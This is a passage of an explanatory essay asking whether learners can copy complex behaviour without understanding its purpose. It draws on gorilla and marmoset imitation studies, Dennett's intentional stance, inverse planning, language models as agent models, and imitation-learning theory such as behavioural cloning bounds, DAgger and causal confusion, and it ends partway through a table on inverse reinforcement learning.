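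Ten of the 12 ate the nettles. They mostly used the same four stages as the mountain gorillas: taking the plant, gathering the leaves into a bundle, processing the bundle and putting it in the mouth. Gorillas left out the processing when they ate willow, which doesn't sting. One of the ten, a female called Mutasi, had never encountered a nettle before. She used all four stages in 32 per cent of her 22 recorded sequences and skipped the processing in 59 per cent. Tennie and colleagues conclude that gorillas have an inborn readiness to eat nettles and mostly work out the rest individually, with social learning playing a minor part at most.

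Mutasi's results support this less strongly than they first appear to. She usually skipped the stage that contains the most elaborate parts of the wild technique, removing the stalks and folding the leaves. She was also with her group when she received the nettles, so she may have watched others handle them.

In *Local traditions in gorilla manual skill*, Byrne, Hobaiter and Klailova (2011) object that the four stages are too broad to reveal anything. It is hard to see how else a gorilla could eat nettles by hand, and Tennie and colleagues themselves call the sequence "practically inevitable". Byrne's team filmed 11 western gorillas at Port Lympne, a zoo in Kent where the animals had eaten European nettles for years, and analysed nine of them closely. These gorillas had two consistent techniques, either eating the leaves and stem together or removing the leaves first, as the mountain gorillas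 do. But they never folded the bundle, and they never took the stalks off the leaves, although they used the same twisting and pulling movements to tear off dirty roots. If practice alone led every gorilla to the best method, the gorillas in Kent should have found these steps too.

This argument depends on folding being as worthwhile in Kent as in Rwanda. Tennie and colleagues report that the African nettle burns through two layers of clothing while the European one does not, so a gorilla eating European nettles may have less to gain from folding. Byrne, who has been stung by both, says he noticed no consistent difference. He and his co-authors accept that their evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sites have different species of both nettle and gorilla.

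The gorillas probably learn something about nettles from one another, but neither study shows that they copy the organisation of the technique. A proper test would give African nettles to young mountain gorillas that had no experienced adults to watch, which is hardly practical with an endangered animal. Byrne and Tanner (2006), in *Gestural Imitation by a Gorilla*, concede that there is very little experimental evidence of apes imitating new responses. Byrne replies that experimenters rarely give apes the many clear demonstrations that parsing needs. Hobaiter and Byrne (2010), in *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual*, offer some support from the wild. They found seven healthy young chimpanzees using a back-scratching method that only the disabled male needed.

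Even proof that gorillas copy the technique would not show that they fail to understand it. A young gorilla may know that folding protects its lips. Byrne claims that it need not know this, because parsing would be enough. That claim rests on the parsing procedure, which works in theory whatever gorillas actually do. But gorillas are still a plausible, unproven example of real animals that copy without understanding.

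### Deutsch's use of Byrne

In a footnote to the 2019 essay, Deutsch cites Byrne's 2003 paper *Imitation as behaviour parsing* to support his claim that behaviours copied without understanding are drastically limited in complexity. Byrne's own emphasis is very different, and he concludes in the abstract that imitating "complex, novel behaviour may not require mentalizing". He also excludes any need to understand "the everyday physics of cause-and-effect", so he is claiming that a learner may be able to copy such behaviour without understanding either the demonstrator's mind or what the steps do.

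In an essay on artificial intelligence, Deutsch (2014) praises Byrne's gorilla research for revealing that apes learn useful behaviours from each other "without ever understanding what they are for". The two largely agree about how apes copy, but Deutsch thinks the method has a much narrower scope.

Judging by *The Evolution of Creativity*, Deutsch would probably answer the abstract by saying that only the order of the elements is new to the ape. Byrne's model does require familiar elements, but a new order can contain a lot of information. Mountain gorillas use 72 distinct elements to prepare thistles, which allow 72^6, or about 139 billion, possible six-step sequences. Most would be useless, but an animal that picks up a good one by watching has learned something it was unlikely to find by luck. Deutsch's own example, fire-making, is also a new arrangement of familiar actions, so it would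 have to be excluded too if such arrangements didn't count as novel.

Deutsch has a better argument when circumstances change, because the sketch covers only the variation that the elder showed. Suppose the only wood available is too hard for the novice to cut. A novice who relies on the sketch is stuck at C, while one who knows that the groove collects hot dust might look for a piece with a natural crack. Understanding helps most in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. That makes it worth having, but it doesn't show that the novice needs it to copy the elder.

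Copying may not be limited to familiar elements. In *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, Voelkl and Huber (2007) let six marmosets watch another marmoset open a plastic film canister with its mouth. They tracked five points on each animal's face, frame by frame, as it opened a canister. A statistical test grouped 13 of the watchers' 14 movements with the demonstrator's rather than with those of untrained marmosets. Voelkl and Huber argue that the demonstrator's movement was one smooth sweep, which the watchers could hardly have assembled from separate actions they already knew. But a marmoset that often bites and levers things may only have adjusted a familiar movement. Opening a canister is also a simple act, so we can infer little about complex skills from this result.

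### Turning what the learner sees into movement

Parsing assumes that when the novice sees the elder rub the stick, the novice recognises the movement as one they can make. Explaining how they do this is the correspondence problem, which Heyes's theory of associative sequence learning is meant to solve. The theory uses two kinds of learned link. "Vertical" links connect seeing a movement with making it, and they can form when a baby watches its own hand close or an adult copies the baby's smile. "Horizontal" links join movements in the order the learner sees them. When the novice watches a new sequence, horizontal links store the order, and vertical links turn each remembered sight into a movement.

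At no step in this process does the learner need to know the reason for a movement. But nothing in the process removes useless movements, so a learner that had only these links would scratch its ear whenever the elder did. Heyes therefore explains only how the novice reproduces a stroke it sees, while Byrne explains how it decides which strokes to keep.

The theory also offers an explanation of mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in macaques. Because these cells respond both to performing an action and to seeing it performed, Heyes takes them to be vertical links in the brain, and holds that ordinary experience produces them. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in people in 2007. They trained volunteers to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After training, seeing one finger move tended to prepare the muscle of the other.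 This shows that learning can change the match between seeing and doing, but not that learning created it.

Others think the matching is inborn. Jones (2012), in *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, describes two versions of this view. Meltzoff and Moore propose a mechanism that matches what a baby sees to its own movements from birth. A second group holds that inherited mirror neurons do the matching. Deutsch's remark about "inborn hacks" fits the inherited view.

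Monkeys have mirror neurons, but most attempts to show that they imitate have failed, which makes it hard to attribute imitation to these cells. Byrne suggests that the cells evolved to help monkeys anticipate one another's next moves, and that great apes later came to use them to divide behaviour into pieces. The cells respond to goal-directed actions such as grasping food, but this does not necessarily support the explanation view, because a cell can respond differently to a grasp and an empty gesture without the monkey knowing what the individual it is watching wants.

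Jones tested the matching accounts on 160 toddlers aged 14 to 31 months. Each saw adults bend an arm and hit a cup with the elbow 18 times. The children almost certainly made both movements already. Only 65 of them bent an arm in response, and almost none of those under two did. This is a problem for the view that an inherited mechanism is enough, and also for the simplest version of the learning account, because toddlers have seen their own arms bend many times. Almost all the children who knew the word "elbow" copied both movements, whatever their age. Heyes's theory can partly explain this, since it allows a word to connect the sight of an action with its performance, but children who know the word may be ahead in other ways as well.

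Voelkl and Huber object that the inborn accounts would require the brain to store too many programs. If the brain held a ready-made program for every possible movement, and each of 600 muscles could only be contracted or relaxed, it would need 2^600 programs, or about 4 × 10^180. This calculation rules out storing every movement separately, but a brain that controlled each muscle separately would need only 600 instructions.

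### Block's lookup table

In Psychologism and Behaviorism (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into a set length of time, and a machine that stores them all. When a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would pass for a sensible person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers who decided what was sensible.

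Block's machine, like the imaginary machine that replays recorded fires, shows that reproducing complex behaviour doesn't logically require understanding, but nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^50, or 10^200, possible 50-word exchanges. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store one exchange, the table would need 10^120 universes.

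Most of those exchanges are nonsense, and Block's programmers would leave them out. But even if only ten words make sense at each point, 10^50 exchanges remain, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. A person who had one every minute for 80 years would have about 42 million. Almost every exchange of that length is therefore new to the people having it, and a learner that had only stored old ones would soon have no stored reply to give.

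A real learner has to generalise from the cases it has seen to new ones, and Byrne's procedure does this on a small scale. The sketch that the novice drew from five fires covers 40 different performances if the rubbing can last up to 20 rounds, with or without bark to peel. The copying view is therefore most plausible for skills like fire-making, which have few stages, frequent demonstrations and results that are easy to see. Conversation varies far more, so a short list of optional steps and loops would not help a learner much. Block's machine avoids this difficulty only because it never has to generalise.

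## The argument that predicting behaviour well leads to knowledge of aims

An elder who wants a fire might rub a stick, borrow an ember from a neighbour or sit under a tree until the rain stops. The description "the elder wants a fire" covers all three actions, but Byrne's sketch would not, because they look nothing alike. On the prediction view, learners come to represent aims because an aim is often the shortest accurate description of what someone does.

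### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance assumes that it will do what its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's procedure, in which the predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly.

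Considering what people want makes it easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them. Predicting this from physics would mean tracing light from the brick to the eye and then signals from nerve to nerve. In a passage that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares a Martian who predicts people by physics alone with an Earthling who thinks about what they want. Many different physical paths lead to the outcome the Earthling expects, so the correct prediction would seem marvellous to anyone who didn't know the Earthling's method.

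*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a standard for deciding whether aims are real or only a convenient way of talking. It counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the picture is a row of black bars with a few dots wrong, it is shorter to give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate any one dot, so a description with nine exceptions takes 90 bits plus the length of the rule. By this standard, the elder's aim can be real even though describing it leaves out details of the behaviour, such as the scratching of an ear.

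One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict what the cells would do next by looking for a good chess move, without calculating the cells one by one, while anyone else would see only a mass of dots.

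### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model how people reason in the other direction, from actions to a goal. The first step is Bayesian updating, with the candidate goals as the hypotheses, and it gives each goal g a probability P(g | past actions). The second step predicts the next action by summing over the goals:

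P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | g) × P(g | past actions)

Each goal contributes a prediction, weighted by how well the goal fits what the agent has already done. Both the prediction and its weight also depend on the surroundings, such as where the walls are.

Suppose the novice thinks the elder is equally likely to be making a fire or decorating the wood. Cutting a groove is equally likely under either goal, so the odds stay even. Then the elder gathers kindling, which is ten times as likely if the goal is to make a fire as it is if the goal is to decorate. The odds become ten to one in favour of fire, and the probability of that goal rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

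This changes what the novice should expect next. Suppose someone making a fire has an 80 per cent chance of now rubbing a stick along the groove, and someone decorating the wood has a 10 per cent chance of doing so to smooth it. Before the elder gathered kindling, the novice would have put the chance of rubbing at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 per cent. After seeing the kindling gathered, the novice should put it at about 74 per cent.

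Byrne's sketch also predicts rubbing at this point, because rubbing came next on other mornings. The two methods differ when something new happens. If a neighbour walks up with a burning branch, someone who wants a fire no longer has a reason to rub, and will probably hold the branch to the kindling. A novice who has never seen this happen can still predict it from the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals this way to predict behaviour when an agent's circumstances change.

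But the prediction depends on knowing what a burning branch does to kindling. In the 2009 model this knowledge comes from a planner, a procedure that works out what each action would cost on the way to each goal. The model then assumes that

P(action | g) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching g by that action)

so cheaper routes are more likely, and a larger β means an agent that strays from them less often. The formula covers new situations only because someone has already told the planner how actions lead to results. This is much of what Deutsch says a learner must understand.

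Baker and colleagues tested the model on adults, who watched a dot move through a simple maze and judged which of three marked places it was heading for. The viewers considered the routes the dot had not taken, so if it went round a wall when a gap led straight to place B, they thought B a less likely goal. In this first experiment, the best version of the model, which allowed the dot's goal to change, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments. A crude rule that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96.

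In the third experiment, the dot sometimes made the same detour from several starting points, and people had to predict its route from a new one. Their answers correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of a model that allowed for a stop on the way, but at only 0.54 with those of an extended version of the crude rule. Inferring goals therefore seems to matter most when a learner has to apply what it has seen to a new situation. However, the experimenters had told people that the dots were intelligent aliens, and in the first experiment that each was moving towards a goal, so we can't conclude that a learner with no idea of goals would acquire one by practising prediction.

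### Agents and devices

Some behaviour is easier to describe without an aim. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of description. A device description says what output follows from each input, while an agent description says what the system is trying to achieve. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the agent description "it wants to win" is far simpler than a device description, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

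Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar point about animals. An animal may look for food in many ways, and different sights and smells may set off each one. Bennett doubts that physiology would show what these behaviours have in common, but they share the goal of getting food.

To compare the two kinds of description, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each. If both start with even odds, then

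P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour across all the candidate goals and D is its average across all the candidate devices. They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The candidate devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, which allows more than 100 trillion fixed rules.

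When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description was well over 200 million times more probable than the agent description. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few simple devices would have reached it at all.

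These classifications depend on which descriptions are available. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. A triangle that moved at random had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither description fitted it well. The experimenters could also steer the triangle themselves, so the calculation classifies only its behaviour and is no evidence of what is inside it.

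However, a goal is a short description only for a learner that already has a planner. Orseau and colleagues notice a version of this problem and suggest handicapping agent descriptions to compensate. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits to write down, a goal takes 20, and a separate rule for each situation takes 50. The planner and goal together are shorter than the rules only if there are more than 200 situations. A novice who has seen one elder make a dozen fires would do better with Byrne's sketch. But the same planner works for other goals and other people, so a learner that watches many people doing many things needs to acquire it only once. The prediction view therefore applies to learners with broad experience.

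### Predicting what people write

Large language models learn from text by a vast number of people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the fact that most writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something and then write. A model is trained only on the resulting text. But to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it needs to predict what else someone with this odd belief would say, and its own information about rutabagas won't help much.

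Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions as they predict the next word. Andreas also claims that these representations shape the text a model produces, much as a writer's state of mind shapes what the writer says.

A small experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article had one author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions. A small neural network learned to predict the text of 10,000 articles without any information about who wrote them. A linear formula could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth word or symbol of a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89 per cent of what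 it produced was consistent with that type.

The network had found a hidden cause of the text without being told about it. But the writers only listed things they believed, and had no aims in doing so. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that prediction can uncover hidden causes, but leaves open whether it can uncover aims, which depend on how actions lead to results. For evidence about aims, Andreas relies on measurements of other models, including one trained on product reviews, which had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

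A learner can also represent an author's aims without having them itself. Andreas says the network as a whole clearly has no communicative intent, since its beliefs change from one article to the next. Similarly, a learner could predict fire-makers perfectly without wanting a fire.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, are trained to predict text. A person can write a product followed by its two prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model predicting the same text gets the product first and has to factorise it to predict the primes. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting those mistakes requires knowledge of the people who make them. Yudkowsky concludes that training calls for a model to represent "the thoughts in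 your mind whose shadow is your text output".

The example of the primes also shows a weakness in the argument. Yudkowsky accepts that GPTs will obviously fail to factorise large numbers. A model that can't factorise a number will spread probability over many possible answers and will often be wrong. It could treat a writer's aims in the same way, as unpredictable noise. So even if perfect prediction would require knowledge of aims, this doesn't show that a real model has acquired any.

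In a related objection, one reader agreed that a GPT's training task is prediction but pointed out that this does not settle what sort of system the training produces. Another argued that a task's difficulty depends on the standard of performance, since humans may be able to predict the internet passably even though none could predict it almost perfectly. A comment on the post, *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, defends the rival term "simulator" because a model can produce whole passages of realistic text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. This is compatible with Andreas's claims, since a simulator would also need some way to keep track of whom it is simulating.

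Later writers have used the argument against people who say that a language model is "just" a next-word predictor. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* repeats Yudkowsky's point to deny that the abilities of the cleverest human writers limit what a model can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the process that shapes a mind from what goes on inside it. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Learning to predict can therefore produce more than statistics about words, but the analogy can't show whether this includes knowledge of aims.

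### When shortcuts are good enough

Training favours a representation of aims only where it improves prediction and nothing simpler does as well. Suppose that of every hundred times the elder gathers dry grass, 99 are for a fire and one is for bedding. A learner with the rule "after dry grass, expect rubbing" is right 99 times out of 100. Working out the elder's aim would add at most one correct prediction in every hundred, and none if the elder never gathered grass for bedding. Predictions based on the rule and on the aim differ only in situations that the learner rarely or never meets.

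Evidence from robotics counts against the idea that learning to predict actions always brings knowledge of aims. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), behavioural cloning typically takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of each task, and the resulting policy can still fail if someone adds clutter or changes the layout. A policy that fails in this way has probably learned something narrower than the purpose of the task. However, these robots learned from far less varied behaviour than language models do.

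Andreas is cautious for a different reason. Learning methods that have to find hidden causes by themselves often find the wrong ones. Andreas suggests that labelling even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help, which would be unnecessary if prediction alone reliably uncovered goals.

### Where the candidate goals come from

A supporter of the explanation view can accept all the mathematics and still object that the researchers supplied the possible goals. Baker and colleagues marked three places in the maze, and Orseau and colleagues provided four balloons. Our novice started with two ideas about the elder's aim, and both are wrong if the elder really wants smoke to drive off insects. Dennett says that an observer finds the chess player in the Game of Life only if "lucky or clever enough to hit on the right perspective". Deutsch would say that finding that perspective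 is the part that takes creativity.

Zandonati and colleagues have a practical way to produce candidate intentions. Their robot sees one to three demonstrations, and a model trained on images and text proposes several possible intentions, written as short computer programs. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been if that were the real intention. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the cycle repeats. In new scenes, the robot's success rate was higher than that of robots using similar models without this checking, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

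A machine can produce candidate goals that nobody listed for it. But the model that proposes them learned from material made by people, and may have learned about purposes from that material. Andreas's encyclopedia is a better reply to Deutsch, because the network began with no list of author types and came to distinguish them through many small adjustments that reduced its errors. Deutsch could still say that the distinction was already among the states the network could reach. This is the same disagreement as whether Bayesian learning can produce a new guess.

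The novice at the campfire has also spent years predicting what other people will do. If this taught the novice about aims, then the novice already knows what purposes people are likely to have and can guess what the groove is for after very few fires. The two views would then give the same description of the afternoon, but they would still disagree about how the novice gained this knowledge and whether someone without it could copy the elder at all.

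### Does a hidden variable count as understanding?

A network that has learned to predict the elder's behaviour might contain a number that is high when the elder is making a fire and low when the elder is decorating wood. Would that network understand what the elder is trying to do?

The number might play no part in the network's predictions. Andreas's second claim rules this out by requiring that changing the representation also changes what the model produces, as it did with the encyclopedia. It also matters how hard the number is to find. With a complicated enough decoding scheme, someone could read almost any goal into almost any network, but the goal would come from the scheme rather than the network. Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion that deals with this problem: a system really has a pattern only if a short program can interpret it that way. The linear formula that identified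 the encyclopedia's authors is about as short as such a program can be.

Dennett sets a weaker requirement, on which a system can follow a rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He also allows that two observers could credit the same person with different beliefs and desires and predict that person about equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which observer is right. Learning theorists have studied a related problem, in which different goals fit the same behaviour. If Dennett is right, there may be no single correct aim for the network to represent.

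Deutsch's standard is stricter because it requires a learner to know what each step contributes as well as what the whole procedure is for. A number that only distinguishes fire from decoration as the goal doesn't include this knowledge. The part of the network that turns the goal into a predicted action would have to contain the knowledge that rubbing makes the ember. If the neighbour arrives with a burning branch and the network stops predicting that the elder will rub the stick, it has probably learned something about what the rubbing is for. If it still predicts rubbing because the number is high, the number only labels a routine.

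## What learning theory shows about copying actions and inferring goals

Cloned robot policies often fail when their surroundings change. Learning theorists also study a simpler case, in which the surroundings stay the same and only the actor changes. The policy learns from the demonstrator's performances and must then perform alone. This case tests the copying view directly because the theory specifies exactly what information the learner receives, which does not include a goal.

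### How small errors grow

Suppose a task has T steps, and a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. Suppose also that it can't recover. Its first mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never went, and it stays off course until the end. It is still on course after t steps with probability (1 − ε)^t, so the expected number of steps off course is

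Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t]

with t running from 1 to T. For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, this comes to about 37. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the answer would be 1.

A longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and more steps for a mistake to spoil. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the policy spends about 5 of 100 steps off course, but about 19 of 200. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected loss is at most T²ε.

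*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video-game policies that failed in situations their demonstrations didn't cover. One learned to steer a racing kart by copying a human player. It kept falling off the track, and more laps of data didn't help, because the player's laps were all much alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. The other learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy often got stuck right up against obstacles, where it had never seen the program play.

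The kart policy failed because its own steering produced frames unlike those it had trained on, according to *An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. Poor prediction was not the cause, since the policy predicted the player's steering almost as well on new frames as on its training frames.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

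Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's solution, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to let the learner act and then ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again and repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. According to the textbook chapter, ordinary cloning with the same number of examples led to three or four falls per lap.

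If ε now means the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, the expected loss over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When u is 3, an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps gives an expected loss of at most 3. For fire-making, u is probably small, since someone whose ember dies can usually start again.

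The same approach works on current robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an operator take over whenever a robot plugging a connector into a socket was about to miss. A small added network learned from these takeovers, and two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

In both cases the corrections show what the demonstrator would do but not why, so a learner can repair its errors without inferring a goal. But this method needs a demonstrator who can judge unfamiliar situations, and that demonstrator may rely on knowing the goal. The novice who has to make fire alone, without the elder's corrections, will at least need to recognise a failed attempt.

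### A better bound for cloning

For years, cloning without corrections seemed a poor method for long tasks because of the T² result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can do much better if training minimises −Σ log π(a | s), the usual loss for behavioural cloning. The log-probabilities of the individual actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so this training picks the policy that makes entire demonstrations most probable.

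Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies the learner is choosing among, and R the most that a performance can be worth. Leaving out constant factors, the old and new limits on the expected loss are

old: R × T × log|Π| / n
new: R × log|Π| / n

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the old limit on the loss is about 1.4R, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed R. The new limit is about 0.014R and does not change with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the loss as a share of R did not grow as the task got longer.

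A policy that has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and can't recover will still spend, on average, 37 steps of a 100-step performance off course. The theorem means that a learner with enough complete demonstrations should not keep making errors at that rate, because its chance of straying at all during a performance is small.

None of this involves a goal. If Deutsch means that copying without understanding is impossible in principle, the theorem is strong evidence against him, since it puts no limit on how intricate the behaviour can be. But the theorem assumes that the demonstrator's rule is already among the learner's candidates, which the textbook chapter calls far too strict for most real problems. Deutsch could say that whoever chose the candidates supplied the missing knowledge. The new limit also requires one rule that covers every step. If the learner has to find a separate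 rule for each step, the factor T comes back.

Imitation is also harder when demonstrators make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that wants to match what an expert does when the expert doesn't slip. If the expert slips at 5 per cent of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no slip, and about one 200-step demonstration in 28,500. The learner needs slip-free demonstrations to see how a clean performance ends, so the number of demonstrations it requires grows exponentially with their length. Byrne's parsing can ignore the elder scratching an ear because the scratch doesn't change the wood, but these slips change what has to happen next. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid the exponential growth by asking the noisy expert for advice in the situations the learner itself reaches.

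In robot control, errors can grow exponentially even without slips. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a setting where, over T steps, error can multiply by 2^T if the policy looks only at the present moment. If the policy instead commits to k actions at a time and predicts whole groups of actions well, error multiplies by at most roughly (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, that is a factor of about a million for single actions and about 1,300 for groups of five. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both grouping actions and collecting more varied demonstrations. Neither remedy requires the learner to know what the actions are for.

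### Copying the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light in one frame strongly predicts braking in the next. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. In the same example, a network that can't see the dashboard drives well.

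The novice could make the same mistake. The elder's palms turn black soon after the rubbing starts and stay black while it continues, so black palms predict rubbing very well. But a novice who learned to rub only when their own palms were black would never start, because the rubbing is what turns them black.

De Haan and colleagues added a small number showing the player's previous action to the screen of Atari games. In Pong, policies trained with the number predicted new demonstrations better but played worse. They also report an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in a realistic video game. The policy given the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but it drove little more than half as far as the other and had about twice as many collisions.

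These results are a problem for the prediction view. The better predictors had learned less about why the demonstrator acted, because every test of their predictions used situations the demonstrator had created. Training on more varied behaviour might remove some false cues, but only if that behaviour includes cases where the cue occurs without the action or the action without the cue.

De Haan and colleagues propose a repair in which the learner considers which features might influence the demonstrator. With n features there are 2^n possible selections, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They trained one network that could act on any selection, let it try some of them in the game, and used the total scores to work out which features mattered. On two simple control tasks this took tens of attempts. Asking the expert also helped on those tasks, but not on the Atari games.

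A learner that has found the right cue may still not know the demonstrator's aim. It can learn that pedestrians cause braking without learning that drivers want to avoid hitting people. The repair therefore teaches the learner which features matter, which is part of the knowledge Deutsch says it needs, but not what the action is for. However, the version that uses scores relies on a signal of success that the demonstrations don't contain.

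Guo and colleagues call this kind of confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They encountered it when their correction network received the robot's intended action as input. The network had to learn the difference between the operator's action and the robot's. It could copy the robot's part of that difference from its input, but it then had to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that more data can't fix this problem, and they solved it by removing the robot's intended action from the network's input.

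### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

The elder may be able to feel dampness in wood that the novice can't. Suppose the wood is damp on half of all days, and the elder peels off the bark on exactly those days. A novice who copies the visible pattern perfectly will peel on half of all days, chosen at random. On a quarter of days, the wood will be damp and still have its bark, so the fire will fail. Peeling every day would take a few extra minutes and always work, but the elder never peels every day.

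More demonstrations wouldn't help this novice, who already has the pattern right. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work on this more general problem, in which a learner who matches the expert may still get poor results because the two sense different things. A novice who knew that the elder wanted a fire, and that damp bark prevents one, could work out that peeling every time is safer.

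*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner saw only part of what its demonstrator saw. The error of cloned policies grew strongly with task length, while the error of policies trained with DAgger grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the demonstrator's rule. The comparison suggests that a mismatch between learner and demonstrator is a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

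*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguish facts that only the demonstrator can see from facts that neither the demonstrator nor the imitator can see. Dampness that the elder can feel is useful information, and the novice may be able to infer it from earlier events, such as the wood steaming when the elder rubbed it. But an unnoticed slope in the ground may both tilt the wood and skew the elder's strokes, so that the novice learns to rub crookedly whenever the wood is tilted.

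Looking at past actions can also mislead the novice. The wood having been peeled is evidence that it was damp only if the elder peeled it, not if the novice did so on a guess.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If copying actions has these weaknesses, a learner might do better to infer the goal and work out its own actions. In Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell represent the goal as a reward and try to infer it from behaviour. They point out that behaviour alone does not identify the reward, because a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour.

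Less trivial rewards can also fit the observed behaviour equally well. Suppose the elder wants either a fire, worth 10, or smoke to drive off insects, worth 7. Rubbing and striking a flint both produce fire and smoke, but they take different amounts of effort.

| Action | Effort | Net value if the elder wants fire | Net value if the elder wants smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rub a stick | 4 | 6 | 3 |
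| Strike a flint | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Sit still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

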